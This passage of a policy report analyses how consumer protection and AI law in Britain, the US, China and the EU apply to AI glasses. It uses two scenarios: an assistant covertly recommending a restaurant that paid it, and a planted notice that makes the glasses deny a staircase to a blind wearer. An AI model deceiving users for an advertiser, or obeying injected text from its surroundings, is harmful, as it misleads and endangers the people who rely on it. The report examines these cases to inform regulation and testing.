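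The case is harder if no restaurant paid, for example if the operator favours restaurants that use its own booking service. The regulator would have to show that the assistant left out something an average consumer needed to know, and that the omission was likely to change the consumer's decision.

According to the lawyer Susan Black, Britain's competition regulator published guidance in March 2026 confirming that consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to other business conduct.

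#### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Its endorsement guides call for disclosing payments that consumers would not expect, and a spoken endorsement needs a spoken disclosure. A written disclosure in the phone app's settings would probably not be enough for Harbour Grill.

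A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 100,000 visitors each overpaid by €11, they would lose €1.1 million in total.

The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of this general rule, although it can fine one that later breaks a settlement or order.

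In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from users' engagement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Neither inquiry is known to concern advice from AI glasses.

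Most state chatbot laws have other aims. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with suicide prevention, children and users who might think they are talking to a person. It excludes stand-alone voice assistants that do not form a continuing relationship with the user. A Texas law bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, which would not cover a bad restaurant recommendation. General state consumer laws are more useful here, and most resemble the FTC's rule.

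#### China

Chinese advertising law requires businesses to mark paid search rankings as advertisements. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited using manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are unusual in requiring providers to take steps to make output more accurate and reliable, but they also forbid output that undermines national unity. The Miiloo toy insists that Taiwan is part of China, as those rules would require of a service in China. A duty of accuracy therefore gives little protection when the government decides what is accurate.

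### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Consumer law covers selling but not political persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers both and carries the highest fines in the table above. An amending regulation published in July 2026 left Article 5(1)(a) in place. It also added bans on AI-generated sexual material, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

A regulator must prove every element of the ban. The table applies each element to the operator of the glasses.

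| Element | Hidden payment from Harbour Grill | Notice beside the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, if the operator hides the payment to mislead visitors | No, because the deception comes from a stranger |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable | The effect is there |
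| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if they would have gone to Anna's | Yes, if they would have stopped |
| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Unlikely for one visitor | Yes |

The ban probably covers neither case. The operator's deception over the restaurant payment causes little harm, and although the notice could cause serious harm, the operator deceives no one. The ban also doesn't cover the attacker who wrote the notice, because putting up a sign is not supplying or using an AI system in the ordinary sense.

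#### Intent

The words "aim or effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that the operator wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But "purposefully manipulative" suggests that somebody designed or chose the technique. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system can also learn manipulation from its training data or users' feedback. The guidelines are not binding, and a court may want more evidence of purpose.

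If the operator gives payments a weight in a ranking formula, a regulator could ask for the formula and rerun it with that weight set to zero. If Anna's then came first, this would be strong evidence that the payment had changed the recommendation. The regulator could not run this test if the model had learned to prefer Harbour Grill from thousands of training examples, and the operator could say, perhaps honestly, that nobody had told the model to prefer it.

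#### Significant harm

Overpaying €11 for dinner would not ordinarily be considered significant harm. But the act also covers harm to groups, its preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, and the Commission's guidelines list scale as a factor to consider. A regulator could therefore add up the losses of 100,000 diners, but the act has no rule on whether many small losses count as one significant harm, as they can in the United States.

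Harm from a change in political opinion would be even harder to prove. Covert arguments barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and a regulator would struggle to show that so small a change had altered a particular person's decision, let alone harmed them.

The preamble also protects common advertising practices that comply with other laws. Hidden advertising does not comply, so the operator could not use this exception. But a regulator who had already proved a hidden payment under consumer law would have little reason to attempt the harder case.

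### Duties to disclose that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk level, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaching it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Synthetic speech, pictures and text must also carry a mark that software can detect. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add it. The law firm Cobalt mentions a voluntary code of practice on how to add the mark.

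These duties do little for someone who already knows that a machine is talking. A more relevant part of Article 50 requires companies that use AI to infer people's emotions from their voice or face to tell those people. This would reveal part of the feedback loop that Rosenberg fears, but not what the system was being used to sell.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require some noticeable labels as well as hidden ones. Synthetic audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

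### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban every business from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already contains a ban, but it applies only to online platforms. The software behind a pair of glasses would probably count as an online interface, even if the wearer uses it only by voice.

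National authorities do most of the enforcement now, but the proposal would also let the Commission investigate widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That could help with glasses, since the same software update can reach wearers in every member state.

One of the more specific rules would require human influencers to disclose advertising in every message, using the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It does not quite cover the Harbour Grill case, because it defines influencers as businesses that use their popularity with an audience, which does not describe an assistant.

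Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, people would choose on first use whether to approve every contract, only certain ones or none. A duty to provide information is meant to prevent shopping agents from becoming "double agents". These articles would apply if the glasses ordered and paid for the meal, but probably not if they only recommended the restaurant.

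*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed act would adequately protect people who use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act entered into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which all the rules would bind businesses by 2030 at the latest.

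### What makers have promised

The commitments Google published for its glasses in November 2026 are almost entirely about recording and privacy. According to Pogorelec, a light comes on when the glasses take a photo or video for the wearer's gallery, and the glasses should not record if somebody covers it. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. Apps may not change how the light behaves or use the camera to identify faces in real time.

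None of these commitments concerns whether an answer is true, where it came from or whether anyone paid for it. Google promises not to use images from questions to Gemini to target advertisements, but that does not rule out paid recommendations.

Meta's promise not to use conversations about health, religion or politics to select advertisements has the same limit. Amazon's publicity about the news organisations that supply Alexa+ is more relevant, but naming them does not guarantee that the assistant's answers are accurate.

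When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it made a more relevant promise, that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. A maker of AI glasses could promise the same, and the promise would have legal force because breaking a public promise to consumers may count as deception under both US and EU law. At present, a regulator who suspected that advertisers had paid to influence answers from Google's or Meta's glasses would have to rely on general rules.

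### Whether new rules are needed

Companies including Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that existing law deals with these harms, as Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The law firm A&L Goodbody made a similar argument before the Commission published its proposal, citing existing rules on platforms, data protection and unfair practices. It also argued that more rules could contradict the EU's aim of simplifying its laws.

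They are largely right about the law on the hidden payment. It is already illegal, and a second ban would not make it easier to find. A regulator would first have to suspect it, which is hard when each visitor hears a different answer and few have reason to complain.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, accepts that current law often prohibits deceptive design but argues that this has not stopped its spread. Regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments, so a list of ten banned practices would give them clearer cases. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That total covers everything from subscriptions to computer games and includes no separate figure for AI glasses.

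Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, also thinks the proposal leaves too much to consumers. Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for addictive features. "Sponsored" labels have only a weak effect on shoppers, which supports a similar worry that disclosure leaves too much to consumers.

Rosenberg wants a ban as well as the disclosures described in the previous section. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he argues that regulators should at least stop AI systems from using people's reactions in real time to persuade them. This ban would apply before anyone suffered significant harm, which the AI Act's ban often would not. But it would be hard to define, because it could also stop an assistant from explaining the allergy warning again when it detects doubt in the wearer's voice, which most people would want it to do.

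Neither the proposed act nor Rosenberg's ban would make a company test its glasses against planted signs like the one in the staircase example. The AI Act requires only systems it classes as high-risk to resist manipulated inputs, and the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 or later. Ordinary AI glasses are unlikely to be in that class. A narrower rule could require such tests for any device whose maker advertises it as a navigation aid for blind people. It would affect few products, and a regulator would only have to check whether the glasses still report a staircase when a notice denies it, not decide which answers are true in general.
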